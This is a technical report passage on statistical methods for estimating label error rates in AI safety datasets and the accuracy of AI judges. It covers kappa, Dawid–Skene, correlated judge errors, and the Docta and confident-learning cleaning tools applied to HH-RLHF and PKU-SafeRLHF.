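Cohen's kappa separates the two pairs. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with $p_e$, the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own overall share of "unsafe" labels but assigned them at random:

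$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Chance-corrected agreement is 1 when two labelers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The random pair scores 0. The careful pair scores only 0.41, because their labels would agree 83.2% of the time by chance.

Kappa is not an error rate, and raters can have very different kappas on different data even when their accuracy stays the same. Walter and Irwig (1988) note in their review of the medical literature, *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, that kappa tends to fall when a condition is very rare or very common. For this reason, they prefer to estimate error rates directly when the data allow it.

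Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, in *When Annotators Disagree*, give a formula that converts kappa into an error rate. With $C$ classes it is

$$p = \left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\left(1-\sqrt{\kappa}\right).$$

With two classes, this reduces to the earlier inversion, because chance agreement is 50% and $\kappa = 2a-1$. The formula assumes that the raters err independently and at the same rate, that every mistake is equally likely, and that all classes are equally common. The next table applies the formula to the careful pair at three base rates.

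| Base rate | Agreement | Kappa | Error rate from the formula | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.3% | 0.72 | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 90.1% | 0.41 | 18.0% | 5.25% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 0.13 | 32.0% | 5.05% |

The formula works on a balanced benchmark but fails badly on ordinary traffic. Quite good raters can therefore have a kappa of 0.41 on rare harms, though that value is also good reason to suspect that many of their "unsafe" labels are wrong.

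Bucarelli and colleagues also estimate the full noise transition matrix $T$ from a table of how often two raters give each combination of labels. If both raters share $T$, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the true class shares, the table is $T^\top D T$, and a matrix square root recovers $T$. The method requires known class shares, symmetric noise and, in the two-class case, a base rate of 50%. In simulations that met these conditions, the estimate of $T$ improved with the square root of the number of items, as their theory predicted. On CIFAR-10N, a set of photographs that three people each labelled, they trained a classifier on the resulting probabilities and got 74.1% accuracy, against 73.6% with majority votes. The gain is small, and the dataset may not satisfy the assumptions.

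### Why three raters are enough

Two raters' votes give too few numbers to estimate all the unknowns. The five unknowns are a sensitivity and a false-positive rate for each rater, plus the base rate. The votes fall into four combinations whose shares add up to one, so they supply only three independent numbers. Three raters have seven unknowns and eight vote combinations, which supply exactly seven numbers. In general, as Walter and Irwig set out, $R$ raters have $2R+1$ unknowns and $2^R-1$ numbers to fit them with, so at least three raters are needed.

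Having as many equations as unknowns isn't quite enough to estimate the error rates. All three raters must have a nonzero Youden's J, since a rater with a J of zero provides no information, and the data must contain both safe and unsafe items. The raters' errors must be independent given the true class. The analyst must also assume that the raters are better than chance, because swapping "safe" and "unsafe" throughout fits the votes equally well.

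Preference labels with one flip rate per rater show most simply why a third rater helps. Writing $a_{12}$ for the agreement between raters 1 and 2, the relation for unequal raters gives

$$(1-2e_1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}.$$

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The right-hand side is $0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, so rater 1 has a flip rate of 10%. The same calculation gives 20% for rater 2 and 30% for rater 3, and none of these estimates uses a reference label.

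### The Dawid–Skene method

The usual method for category labels, such as safe and unsafe, comes from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They developed it for patient records, and in one example five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery.

1. Start from majority votes. Give each item a probability $w_i$ of being unsafe, equal to 1 if most raters called it unsafe and 0 otherwise.
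2. Treat those probabilities as the truth and estimate the base rate and each rater's confusion matrix. With $x_{ik}=1$ when rater $k$ labelled item $i$ unsafe, and 0 otherwise, and $N$ items,

$$\pi = \frac{\sum_i w_i}{N}, \qquad s_k = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_{ik}}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad q_k = \frac{\sum_i (1-w_i)x_{ik}}{\sum_i (1-w_i)},$$

where $s_k$ is the rater's sensitivity and $q_k$ the false-positive rate.

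3. Recompute each item's probability by Bayes' theorem. Multiply $\pi$ by the chance that an unsafe item would get exactly these votes, multiply $1-\pi$ by the chance that a safe item would, and divide the first product by the sum of the two.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure".

At step 3, suppose three raters have error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the same on safe and unsafe items, and they vote unsafe, safe and safe on one item. An unsafe item would get those votes with probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054, and a safe item with probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. If half of all items are unsafe, the probability that this one is unsafe is 0.054/0.110, or 49%. The best rater's vote almost cancels the other two, whereas a majority vote would label the item safe.

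With a base rate of 5%, the same votes give

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.054}{0.05\times 0.054 + 0.95 \times 0.056} = 4.8\%.$$

Reversing all three votes, so that the majority votes unsafe, raises the probability that the item is unsafe to only 5.2%. Even a unanimous "unsafe" from these three raters would be right only 82% of the time. When harms are rare, a majority vote of mediocre raters labels many harmless items unsafe. The method corrects for this by estimating the base rate along with the raters' errors.

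### Three readers of chest X-rays

Walter and Irwig illustrate the effect of the iteration with a medical example. Three experienced readers separately checked for thickening of the lung lining in X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. At least two readers found it in 76 men, and all three found it in 34.

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
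| Miss rate, majority vote as the truth | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate, fitted model | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% | 5.4% |

Applying steps 2 and 3 once to their counts raises Reader 1's estimated miss rate from 14.5% to about 17%, and further rounds raise it to 23.5%. Using the majority as the reference makes every reader look too accurate, because it counts a diseased man as healthy whenever two readers miss him. By the model's estimates, about 17 of the roughly 91 affected men had a positive reading from one reader or none.

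The estimates of miss rates are also very imprecise. Reader 1's miss rate has a standard error of 11 points and a 95% interval from about 2% to 45%, because the estimate depends on only about 91 men. The false-positive rate is 1.1%, with a standard error of 0.4 points. A team that collects three labels on each of 1,700 ordinary chatbot conversations should likewise expect useful estimates of false alarms and a poor estimate of missed harms.

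Reader 2 looks the worst of the three. Walter and Irwig caution that Reader 2 may have used different criteria, and that the figures would look the same if Readers 1 and 3 tended to make the same mistakes.

### When raters share their mistakes

Their caution matters a great deal for AI judges. Suppose a human rater flips 10% of preference labels, and two judges built on the same model each flip 20%, always on the same pairs and independently of the human's errors. The judges always agree with each other, and each agrees with the human on 74% of pairs. From these agreement rates, the three-rater formula estimates a flip rate of zero for the judges and 26% for the human, even though the human is the most accurate of the three.

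A misreading that all raters share is worse, because it can't be detected from the votes. Suppose 500 of 10,000 items are unsafe, and 100 of those are so well disguised that all the raters treat them like safe items. Each rater misses 5% of the other unsafe items and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, so each rater's true miss rate is 23.6%. But the votes have the same distribution as if the disguised items were safe, so the method reports a miss rate of 5% and a base rate of 4%. Adding more items or raters would not correct these estimates.

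With four or more raters, an analyst can test whether raters err independently by checking whether the fitted model reproduces the observed vote combinations. This is possible because four raters give fifteen numbers to fit and only nine unknowns. The test can detect a pair of raters who err together, although Walter and Irwig warn that it may have low power. It can't detect the 100 disguised items, because the model fits those votes perfectly.

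Medical researchers have dealt with dependent errors for decades. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons for dependence: several tests may measure the same biomarker, and all of them may work better on severe cases. Similarly, safety raters may all react to the same keywords and all find blunt requests easy. Independence sometimes holds. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* found no convincing evidence of correlated errors between laboratory methods for reading a gene variant. But those laboratory errors probably have more varied causes than the errors of people reading the same ambiguous policy.

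### How much AI judges' errors overlap

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured directly how much judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They judged 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and the majority label was the reference. All nine models agreed on 319 items, and their answer was wrong on 9.1% of these. Judges of the same accuracy whose errors were independent would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the items they agreed on.

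The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. This figure is the number of judges divided by the design effect from cluster sampling. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the design effect was 1 + 8 × 0.39, or 4.1. Using models from different companies barely helped, and the most correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

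Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible answers, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people had disagreed. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Dawid–Skene did not improve on a simple majority vote, matching the reference on 70.7% of items compared with 72.0%. On a different reasoning task, it did slightly better than the majority (89.5% against 88.7%).

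Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on data that included 300 safety-preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. For these pairs, they counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the dataset's preference label.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.27 | 2.95 | 66.3% |
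| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| Six frontier models and five small ones | 67% | 0.25 | 3.11 | 71.3% |

The three strongest models come from different companies, but their majority vote was no better than their average member. On RewardBench, a general preference benchmark, the same three were right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Applying the three-rater formula to their votes would therefore give flip rates that are much too low.

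The safety figures could also partly reflect wrong labels in the dataset. When a label is wrong, good judges all disagree with it, and this counts as a shared error. If about 24% of the PKU-SafeRLHF labels were flipped and each frontier judge were independently wrong on 9% of pairs, their average accuracy would still be 71% and their error correlation still 0.60. This scenario can't fully explain the figures, because a majority vote would then match about 74% of the labels instead of the observed 68%. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly flipping up to 10% of RewardBench's, which raised the correlation among the small models only from 0.21 to 0.23. Their test is weaker evidence about frontier judges on safety pairs, where the labels and the judges conflict far more often.

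You can't tell from the votes alone whether a dataset has bad labels or a panel has shared blind spots, because both produce similar patterns. Hossain and colleagues recommend using about 100 trusted labels to measure the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. Even a reference set that small makes it safer to rely on error rates estimated from agreement.

### Asking the same rater twice

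Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose monitoring preference raters through repeated labels because a reference may not exist. In their model, a rater judges a share $\eta$ of the pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. They study how many checks it takes to estimate $\eta$.

Comparing the rater with an expert works badly on close pairs. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of people prefer the first response, and the expert and a careful rater each choose as a randomly picked person would. They will agree only 58% of the time, while a rater who flips coins will agree with the expert 50% of the time. Liu and colleagues calculated that on PKU-SafeRLHF and two other datasets, even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 checked pairs per rater to tell fully careful raters from somewhat careless ones.

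Showing the rater some pairs twice gives a much stronger signal. If $\delta$ measures how often a careful rater has no stable preference, the chance of the same answer both times is

$$\frac{1+\eta(1-\delta)}{2}.$$

When $\delta$ is near zero, a careful rater repeats nearly every answer and a rater who flips a coin repeats about half, however much raters disagree with one another. But the comparison with expert checks relies on assumed values of $\delta$, and the ordinary raters described earlier often changed their own answers.

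The estimate also depends on whether a rater's attention lapses on the same pairs each time. With $\delta = 0$, this formula gives $\eta = 80\%$ for a rater who repeats 90% of their answers, so they answer at random on a fifth of the pairs. If lapses instead occur independently on each occasion, the agreement is $(1+\eta^2)/2$, and the same rater answers at random only 11% of the time.

Repeated labels can't expose a rater who is consistently wrong about the policy, like Ben in the earlier example. They will expose a rater who always picks the response on the left, but only if the team swaps the responses when it shows the pair again.

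## Can an algorithm estimate the error rate from the dataset alone?

Most safety datasets have only one label per item, so there are no repeated labels to compare. Two kinds of algorithm instead check each label against the rest of the dataset. The neighbour method compares each label with the labels of similar texts. Confident learning trains a model on the labels and flags items where the model's prediction conflicts with the label. Both can process hundreds of thousands of labels without a reviewer, but they rely on assumptions that safety data often violate. Published estimates of the error rate in Anthropic's preference data alone range from 5% to 39%.

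### The neighbour method

Several estimates in earlier sections came from Docta, a program that Zhu and colleagues built. Its premise is that two texts with nearly the same content belong to the same true class, so their labels can stand in for two raters' labels of a single text. It works in four steps:

1. A pretrained language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
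2. For each text, the program finds the two nearest neighbours, using the angle between embeddings as the distance.
3. It counts how often each combination of labels occurs in these trios.
4. It searches for the base rate and transition matrix that best reproduce the counts, assuming that the three texts share a true class and that their labels go wrong independently and at the same rates.

With two classes there are three unknowns: the base rate $\pi$, the sensitivity $s$ and the false-positive rate $q$. Let $c_1$ be the share of labels that are "unsafe", $c_2$ the share of neighbouring pairs in which both labels are "unsafe", and $c_3$ the share of trios in which all three are. Then

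$$c_1 = \pi s + (1-\pi)q, \qquad c_2 = \pi s^2 + (1-\pi)q^2, \qquad c_3 = \pi s^3 + (1-\pi)q^3.$$

One neighbour would supply only the first two equations, which is why the method needs two. The solutions $s$ and $q$ are the roots of $x^2 - ax + b = 0$, where

$$a = \frac{c_3 - c_1c_2}{c_2 - c_1^2}, \qquad b = ac_1 - c_2.$$

Suppose 55% of labels are "unsafe", both labels are "unsafe" in 42.5% of pairs, and all three are "unsafe" in 36.85% of trios. Then $a = 1.1$ and $b = 0.18$, so the sensitivity is 90%, the false-positive rate is 20% and the base rate is 50%. This is the three-rater calculation, simplified because one labelling process produced all the labels. Like the three-rater version, it works only if the labels are better than chance.

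### From an error rate to a list of errors

The transition matrix doesn't show which labels are wrong. Docta finds those in a separate stage, by scoring each item on how well its label matches its neighbours' labels. If a share $v_s$ of the neighbours are labelled safe and a share $v_u$ unsafe, an item labelled safe gets the score

$$\frac{v_s}{\sqrt{v_s^2 + v_u^2}}.$$

For each label, the program uses the matrix and Bayes' theorem to work out how many of the items with that label truly belong to the other class. It then sorts all the items with that label by score and flags that many, starting with the lowest. If every wrong label scored lower than every correct one, the program would flag exactly the wrong ones.

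By that rule, the share of flagged labels should equal the estimated error rate, but in the published results, Docta changed a much smaller share of labels. The last column gives the share of wrong labels in a separate check of about 200 random items per dataset.

| Dataset | Safe items labelled unsafe (estimated) | Unsafe items labelled safe (estimated) | Labels changed | Wrong in random check |
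|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, toxicity | 29.7% | 22.7% | 4.82% | 9.0% |
| BeaverTails | 15.4% | 11.1% | 6.96% | 10.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 12.5% | 10.7% | 4.46% | 8.5% |
| Anthropic red-team conversations | 17.4% | 18.7% | 12.36% | |
| Anthropic harmlessness pairs, split | 49.8% | 50.2% | 15.11% | |

For BeaverTails, the matrix implies an overall error rate between 11.1% and 15.4%, whatever the base rate, so Docta changed at most about 63% of the labels it estimated to be wrong. Zhu and colleagues describe the cleaning as conservative. When they ran the estimator again on the cleaned labels, it still gave error rates of 8.2% and 7.0%. The gap between estimated errors and changed labels is largest for the split harmlessness pairs, where the matrix implies that half of the labels are wrong and Docta changed 15%.

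This study reports that an average of 6.16% of labels were wrong across 11 datasets. That figure is the average share of labels changed, and the study's own matrices show that it understates the error rate. The 11 datasets come from only five sources. Seven are different labels (toxicity, threat, insult and so on) on the same two million Civil Comments, with between 2.22% and 5.74% of labels changed in each. The other four are the conversation datasets in the table. Without the split harmlessness pairs, the average would be 5.3%.

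The toxicity matrix can't be right for the whole dataset. If 29.7% of non-toxic comments and 77.3% of toxic ones carry the label "toxic", then at least 29.7% of all comments must carry it, but the paper reports that 14% do. Estimating the matrix on a sample with equal numbers of each label could cause this mismatch, because oversampling the "toxic" labels inflates the apparent false-positive rate.

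### What reviewers found

The random check is the most direct test. One person labelled about 200 items from each of three datasets after reading the labels and explanations given by two versions of ChatGPT, so the person's labels aren't independent of the models' mistakes. For BeaverTails, the 10.7% estimate has a 95% interval of about 7% to 16%, which fits the matrix better than the 6.96% figure does.

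Zhu and colleagues ran a larger check on the toxicity labels. In-house annotators relabelled 1,000 random comments that Docta had flagged and 1,000 that it hadn't. They found 604 wrong labels, 415 of them in the flagged group, and the paper reports this as a hit rate of 68.7%. But the two groups were the same size only by design. Docta flagged 4.82% of the comments, so the flagged group stands for a small part of the dataset:

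| | Share of all comments | Wrong in the sample | Wrong, as a share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.82% | 41.5% | 2.0% |
| Not flagged | 95.18% | 18.9% | 18.0% |

By this reference, 20% of the toxicity labels are wrong, and Docta found about a tenth of them. Changing every flagged label would fix errors on 2.0% of comments and introduce errors on 2.8%, leaving the dataset slightly worse.

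The random check gives a much better result for the same labels, with accuracy rising from 91.0% to 95.3% after cleaning. Since cleaning changed 4.82% of labels, this gain implies that about 94% of the changes were right, compared with 41.5% in the larger check. A sample of 200 contains only about ten changed labels, so chance may explain part of the gap, but most of it probably comes from the reference labels. Zhu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least 30% of its original raters had called it toxic, so a single annotator using their own judgement will often reject a "toxic" label that most of the raters would also have rejected.

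Of the 1,000 flagged comments, Docta proposed changing 903 to "toxic" and 97 to "non-toxic". The annotators agreed with 38% of the changes to "toxic" and 75% of the changes to "non-toxic".

The paper also estimates that the program saves about 90% of the human work of finding mislabelled toxic comments, assuming they make up 3% of the dataset and so are hard to find by random reading. In the larger check, flagged labels of both kinds were wrong 2.2 times as often as unflagged ones, which implies that the program saves about 54% of the work of finding errors in general.

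### Training on the cleaned labels

Zhu and colleagues then trained classifiers on the original and the cleaned labels. On BeaverTails, BERT's accuracy rose from 88.4% to 92.1%. But they tested each classifier on the same kind of labels it was trained on, and cleaned labels are easier to predict even when they are wrong, because the program made them agree with the labels of similar texts. On the test items where the original and cleaned labels matched, accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 92.1%. That test is fairer to the original labels, although it leaves out every disputed item.

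The 2,000 comments from the human check make a better test. Cleaning raised BERT's F1 on them from 47.3 to 53.9 and GPT-2's from 41.3 to 55.2. Since most changes in the flagged sample went from "non-toxic" to "toxic", the retrained classifiers probably flag more comments. F1 can rise when a classifier catches more toxic comments, even if it also raises many false alarms. So the higher F1 doesn't contradict the finding that most of the changed labels were wrong.

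### Confident learning

Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang published in 2021, uses a classifier's predictions where Docta uses neighbours. The open-source tool Cleanlab implements it. Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023), in *AQuA*, a benchmark for methods that find label errors, describe its central quantity as a "confident joint", an estimate of how often each observed label goes with each true class. The usual procedure is:

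1. Split the dataset into, say, five parts. Train a classifier on four of them and predict the fifth, then repeat until every item has a prediction from a model that never trained on its label.
2. Set a threshold for each class: the average probability that the classifier gives that class among the items that carry its label.
3. Count an item as confidently belonging to a class if its predicted probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches both thresholds, use the likelier class. Leave out items that reach neither.
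4. Tabulate the observed labels against the confident classes, and scale each row up to the number of items with that label.

The thresholds compensate for a classifier that is generally less sure about one class. Suppose the average is 0.80 for items labelled unsafe and 0.90 for items labelled safe. An item labelled safe counts as a probable error if its predicted probability of being unsafe is 0.85. If that probability is 0.60, the item is left out of the count because it reaches neither threshold.

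Consider 10,000 items with these counts:

| | Confidently safe | Confidently unsafe | All items with this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled safe | 4,500 | 300 | 6,000 |
| Labelled unsafe | 300 | 2,700 | 4,000 |

Among the 6,000 items labelled safe, 300 of the 4,800 confident ones look unsafe, which scales to 375. Among the 4,000 labelled unsafe, 300 of the 3,000 confident ones look safe, which scales to 400. The estimated error rate is therefore 775/10,000, or 7.75%. The estimated false-positive rate is 400/6,025, or 6.6%, and the false-negative rate is 375/3,975, or 9.4%. But only 600 items, or 6%, conflict confidently with their labels. Cleanlab can flag either those 600 or the estimated number of errors in each group, starting with the labels to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. A published share of flagged items is therefore not the same quantity as an estimated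 error rate, and it depends on the settings.

The method's estimate is also unreliable when the classifier can't predict the labels at all. If its probabilities vary from item to item but are unrelated to the labels, the threshold for each class is the classifier's average probability for that class. About half of the items then fall on the side of the threshold opposite to their label, so the tool flags about 50% of the dataset. A figure near 50% may therefore mean that the labels are random, that the classifier is too weak, or that the text of a single item doesn't contain what determined its label.

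Goswami and colleagues treat finding individual errors as the most general problem, because anyone who knows which labels are wrong can also calculate the error rate. That calculation requires a list of errors with few omissions and few false entries. Docta's list for the toxicity labels omitted nine in ten errors, by the in-house annotators' standard.

### Four figures for Anthropic's data

Researchers have estimated the error rate of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset with both methods, and with a third that uses a reward model. Zhu and colleagues made two of these estimates, both for the harmlessness portion only. Docta flagged 5.4% of the preferences when they kept the pairs whole, and changed 15.11% of the labels when they split the pairs into separate conversations.

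The reward-model figure comes from *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), which aims to reduce the human labelling needed to train chatbots. The researchers trained a reward model on all 161,000 training pairs in HH-RLHF, covering both helpfulness and harmlessness. They then scored the same pairs with it and reversed the label wherever the model scored the rejected response higher. This reversed 25% of the preferences in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of Reddit summaries.

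To check whether the reversals helped, Xu and colleagues trained chatbots on both versions of the labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each chatbot's answers with those of a model that had not been trained on preferences. On 4,000 test prompts, the chatbot trained on the original HH-RLHF labels won 51.0% of comparisons, and the one trained on the reversed labels won 55.7%. For the summaries, the win rate rose from 59.4% to 60.2%, a gain small enough to be chance. The HH-RLHF result suggests that the reversals did more good than harm, as judged by Claude. It doesn't show that a quarter of the labels were wrong, since reversals that were right only 60% of the time could also produce a gain.

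The highest figure, 38.97% for HH-RLHF, is from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They ran Cleanlab on five public datasets and reported the share of items it flagged in each as that dataset's "estimated noise ratio". In HH-RLHF, Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of 321,600 items.

| Figure | Data | What carries a label | What the figure counts |
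|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | Harmlessness, over 42,000 pairs | A whole pair | Preferences that Docta flagged |
| 15.11% | Harmlessness, same pairs split | One conversation or response | Labels that Docta changed |
| 25% | Helpfulness and harmlessness, 161,000 pairs | A whole pair | Preferences that a reward model contradicted |
| 38.97% | 321,600 items, probably both halves of 160,800 pairs | Probably one response | Labels that Cleanlab flagged |

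Pan and colleagues almost certainly split each HH-RLHF pair into two items, with the chosen response in one class and the rejected one in the other. They don't describe how they formatted the dataset, but their method needs a separate label for each response, and the dataset supplies only "chosen" and "rejected". Their 321,600 items are also twice 160,800, which rounds to the 161,000 pairs in the reward-model study.

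Format explains a large part of the spread. Splitting the pairs, which itself creates category errors, nearly tripled the figure from the same program on the same harmlessness data. Cleanlab's 38.97% lies between the 15.11% that Docta changed and the 50% in Docta's matrix for the split data. It is also close to what Cleanlab would flag if a classifier could hardly tell chosen responses from rejected ones without seeing both. The highest figure that Pan and colleagues report, 47.77%, is for another human preference dataset, SHP, taken from Reddit. By calling this "severe corruption", they treat unpredictable labels as wrong.

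The 5.4% and 25% figures both describe whole pairs, so format can't explain the difference between them. The data differ, since only about a quarter of the 161,000 pairs are about harmlessness, but the method matters more. The 25% is the rate at which a fallible model disagrees with fallible labels. By the formula for two imperfect labellers, if 5.4% of the labels were wrong and the reward model were independently wrong on 22% of pairs, they would disagree on 25%. If the model never erred, 25% would be the flip rate. Because the model was trained on the same labels, it probably learned some of their errors, which lowers the disagreement.

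Close calls would produce a similar figure even if raters were never careless. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters pick the worse response 25% of the time when the reward gap is 1.1. The 24.5% error rate implied by comparing Anthropic's researchers with its crowd workers also includes close calls, so it isn't clear support for the 25%.

The 5.4% estimate is doubtful for a different reason. To apply the neighbour method to pairs, Zhu and colleagues joined the two conversations into one text and labelled it by whether the second was more harmful than the first. Two pairs about the same subject will be neighbours, but their subject doesn't determine which conversation is worse, the first or the second, so the assumption that neighbours share a class has little basis here. The paper reports no human check of the flagged pairs. Llama 2, trained on the original pairs, predicted only 63.7% of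 held-out labels correctly. A 5.4% flip rate would allow much higher accuracy, so either most of the remaining pairs were hard for the model or more of the labels were wrong.

The two estimates for PKU-SafeRLHF also come from different releases. Docta's 4.46% is for the binary safety tags in the 2023 release. Pan and colleagues got 1.44% by running Cleanlab on 118,251 items from a later release, after merging its severity levels into two classes. People and an AI system had labelled that release jointly, and the classifier used a language model's embeddings, so the low figure could reflect either cleaner labels or agreement between two language models. Pan and colleagues used it to justify treating the labels as reliable ground truth, whereas the random check of the 2023 release found 8.5% of labels wrong.

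### Similar texts with different answers

The neighbour method's main assumption is weakest in safety data because a small change in wording can turn a harmless text into a harmful one. "How do I keep my sister from finding her birthday present?" and "How do I keep my sister from finding her insulin?" are worded almost identically but should have different labels. HaloGuard's synthetic corpus pairs harmful prompts with similarly worded harmless ones. On such a corpus, the method would estimate a high error rate even if every label were correct.

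The algorithm cannot distinguish neighbourhoods that mix safe and unsafe texts from neighbourhoods with label errors. Suppose every label is correct, but half of the texts lie in regions that are 90% unsafe and half in regions that are 10% unsafe, and the neighbours are otherwise random. The label counts are then the same as if every region were entirely safe or entirely unsafe and 10% of the labels were wrong. The algorithm will return a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and more data will not correct these estimates.

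This problem is inherent in datasets with several responses to each prompt. An embedding of a prompt with its response reflects mostly the topic, so the nearest neighbour of a refusal is often a harmful answer to the same question. In an earlier release of PKU-SafeRLHF, about one in six pairs of responses had one safe and one unsafe response. If each response's neighbours were other answers to its own prompt and differed from it in safety that often, correct labels would appear to have an error rate of about 9%, by the formula for two raters' agreement. The matrix for PKU-SafeRLHF shows error rates of 12.5% and 10.7%, so mixed pairs could account for much of the apparent error.

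*Beyond Images* (Zhu, Wang and Liu, 2022), an earlier paper by three of the researchers behind Docta, compared three estimators, including the neighbour method and confident learning, on tables and text with known transition matrices and an average noise rate of about 30%. The error is the average difference between the estimated and true entries of the matrix. With two classes, an error of 0.1 means that an estimate is off by 10 percentage points on average, such as 20% or 40% for a true rate of 30%. Guessing 50% for every entry would give an error of 0.2. The estimators' error was at least 0.1 in 57% of tests and at least 0.05 in 83%.

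They blame the features, because an embedding also encodes uninformative words such as "the" and "is", which affect which texts count as close. Their remedy separates the embedding into uncorrelated parts and gives less weight to those that carry little information about the noisy labels. Because the remedy bases these weights on the noisy labels, a feature that only predicts the raters' mistakes would also get more weight. In the later safety study, the researchers used ordinary cosine similarity.

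### Mistakes that the whole dataset shares

Besides flagging correct labels in mixed neighbourhoods, an algorithm can miss mistakes that raters make consistently. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 refusals of harmful requests, and raters labelled 700 of them unsafe because they judged the request instead of the response. A classifier trained on those labels will learn that refusals are usually unsafe and give each one a roughly 0.7 probability of being unsafe. If that probability reaches confident learning's threshold, the method will flag the 300 correct labels and none of the 700 wrong ones. The neighbour method will do the same, because most of each refusal's neighbours are labelled unsafe. Automatically cleaning the dataset would then raise the error rate on refusals from 70% to 100%.

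Holding out the item's own label doesn't help, because the same mistake appears elsewhere in the training data. Using an outside model that never trained on this dataset would reduce the influence of the raters' systematic errors but introduce the model's own. Both algorithms measure how far labels depart from a local pattern, so they are best at finding isolated mistakes. For example, Docta could find the mislabeled Amazon refusal in BeaverTails only because most similar refusals were labeled correctly.

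Docta fits one matrix to the whole dataset, so it underestimates the error rate when that rate varies from item to item, as also happens with repeated labels. Suppose half of the texts are safe and half unsafe, and in each class half are easy, with 2% of labels wrong, and half are hard, with 40% wrong. The true error rate is 21%. If neighbours always match in both class and difficulty, the three equations give an error rate of 15%, because the labels of neighbouring hard texts are both wrong more often than a single matrix predicts.

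Zhu and colleagues propose fitting a separate matrix to each group of similar texts. This works only if difficulty varies between groups and is constant within them, but a group of texts on the same topic may mix disguised requests with blunt ones. Splitting the data into groups also leaves fewer trios for each estimate.

These biases push the estimate in opposite directions, so it can't serve as an upper or a lower bound. In a dataset with mixed neighbourhoods and many shared mistakes, they might even cancel out and give the right number by accident.

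### What a small relabelled sample adds

A reference set doesn't need any of these assumptions. Hedderich, Zhu and Klakow (2021), in *Analysing the Noise Model Error for Realistic Noisy Label Data*, work out how accurate a transition matrix is when a team estimates it from a few items with both reference and observed labels. If $n_i$ items truly belong to class $i$ and $m_{ij}$ of them carry the observed label $j$, the estimate is $m_{ij}/n_i$. It is right on average, and with a fixed $n_i$ its variance is

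$$\frac{T_{ij}(1-T_{ij})}{n_i}.$$

The total expected squared error of the matrix is the sum of these variances, so doubling the sample size halves it. The formula closely matched simulations with artificial label errors, except for slight deviations when the sample was very small and the noise level was high.

The number of items from each class matters as much as the total. For the labeller with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, 400 reference labels split evenly between the classes give a standard error of 2.1 points for the false-negative rate. A random sample of 400 items from data with a 5% base rate would contain only about 20 unsafe items, which raises that standard error to about 6.7 points and makes the total squared error of the matrix about seven times as large.

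To get a fixed number of examples per class, Hedderich and colleagues suggest asking annotators to supply them, then running the original labelling process on them. This is easy when the labeller is a classifier, but human raters would have to label the new examples alongside their ordinary work. The examples would probably also be too easy, as gold items often are. Sampling the dataset itself by observed label or risk score avoids both problems.

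The algorithms can still help choose which items to relabel, but the benefit depends on how well their flags separate wrong labels from right ones. For the toxicity labels, stratifying the sample by Docta's flags would reduce the standard error of the estimated overall error rate by only about 1% compared with a random sample of the same size. The gain is small because the flagged group is small and the unflagged labels contain many errors.

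A small sample can also test the neighbour assumption before anyone relies on it. A team could draw 200 random pairs of neighbours and have reviewers label both texts without seeing the observed labels. If the two true classes differ in 15% of pairs, the neighbour method would give an error rate of about 8% even if every observed label were correct. Comparing the 400 reference labels with the observed ones also gives a direct estimate of the error rate, with a standard error that accounts for the pairing.

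## How often are safety classifiers and AI judges wrong?

In studies from 2025 and 2026, safety classifiers and AI judges missed from 1% to 84% of harmful items and wrongly flagged up to 27% of harmless ones. Much of that spread comes from differences in the material judged and in how researchers chose the items to check. HaloGuard's developers found that wrong benchmark labels also inflate some of the figures.

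### The AI Security Leaderboard

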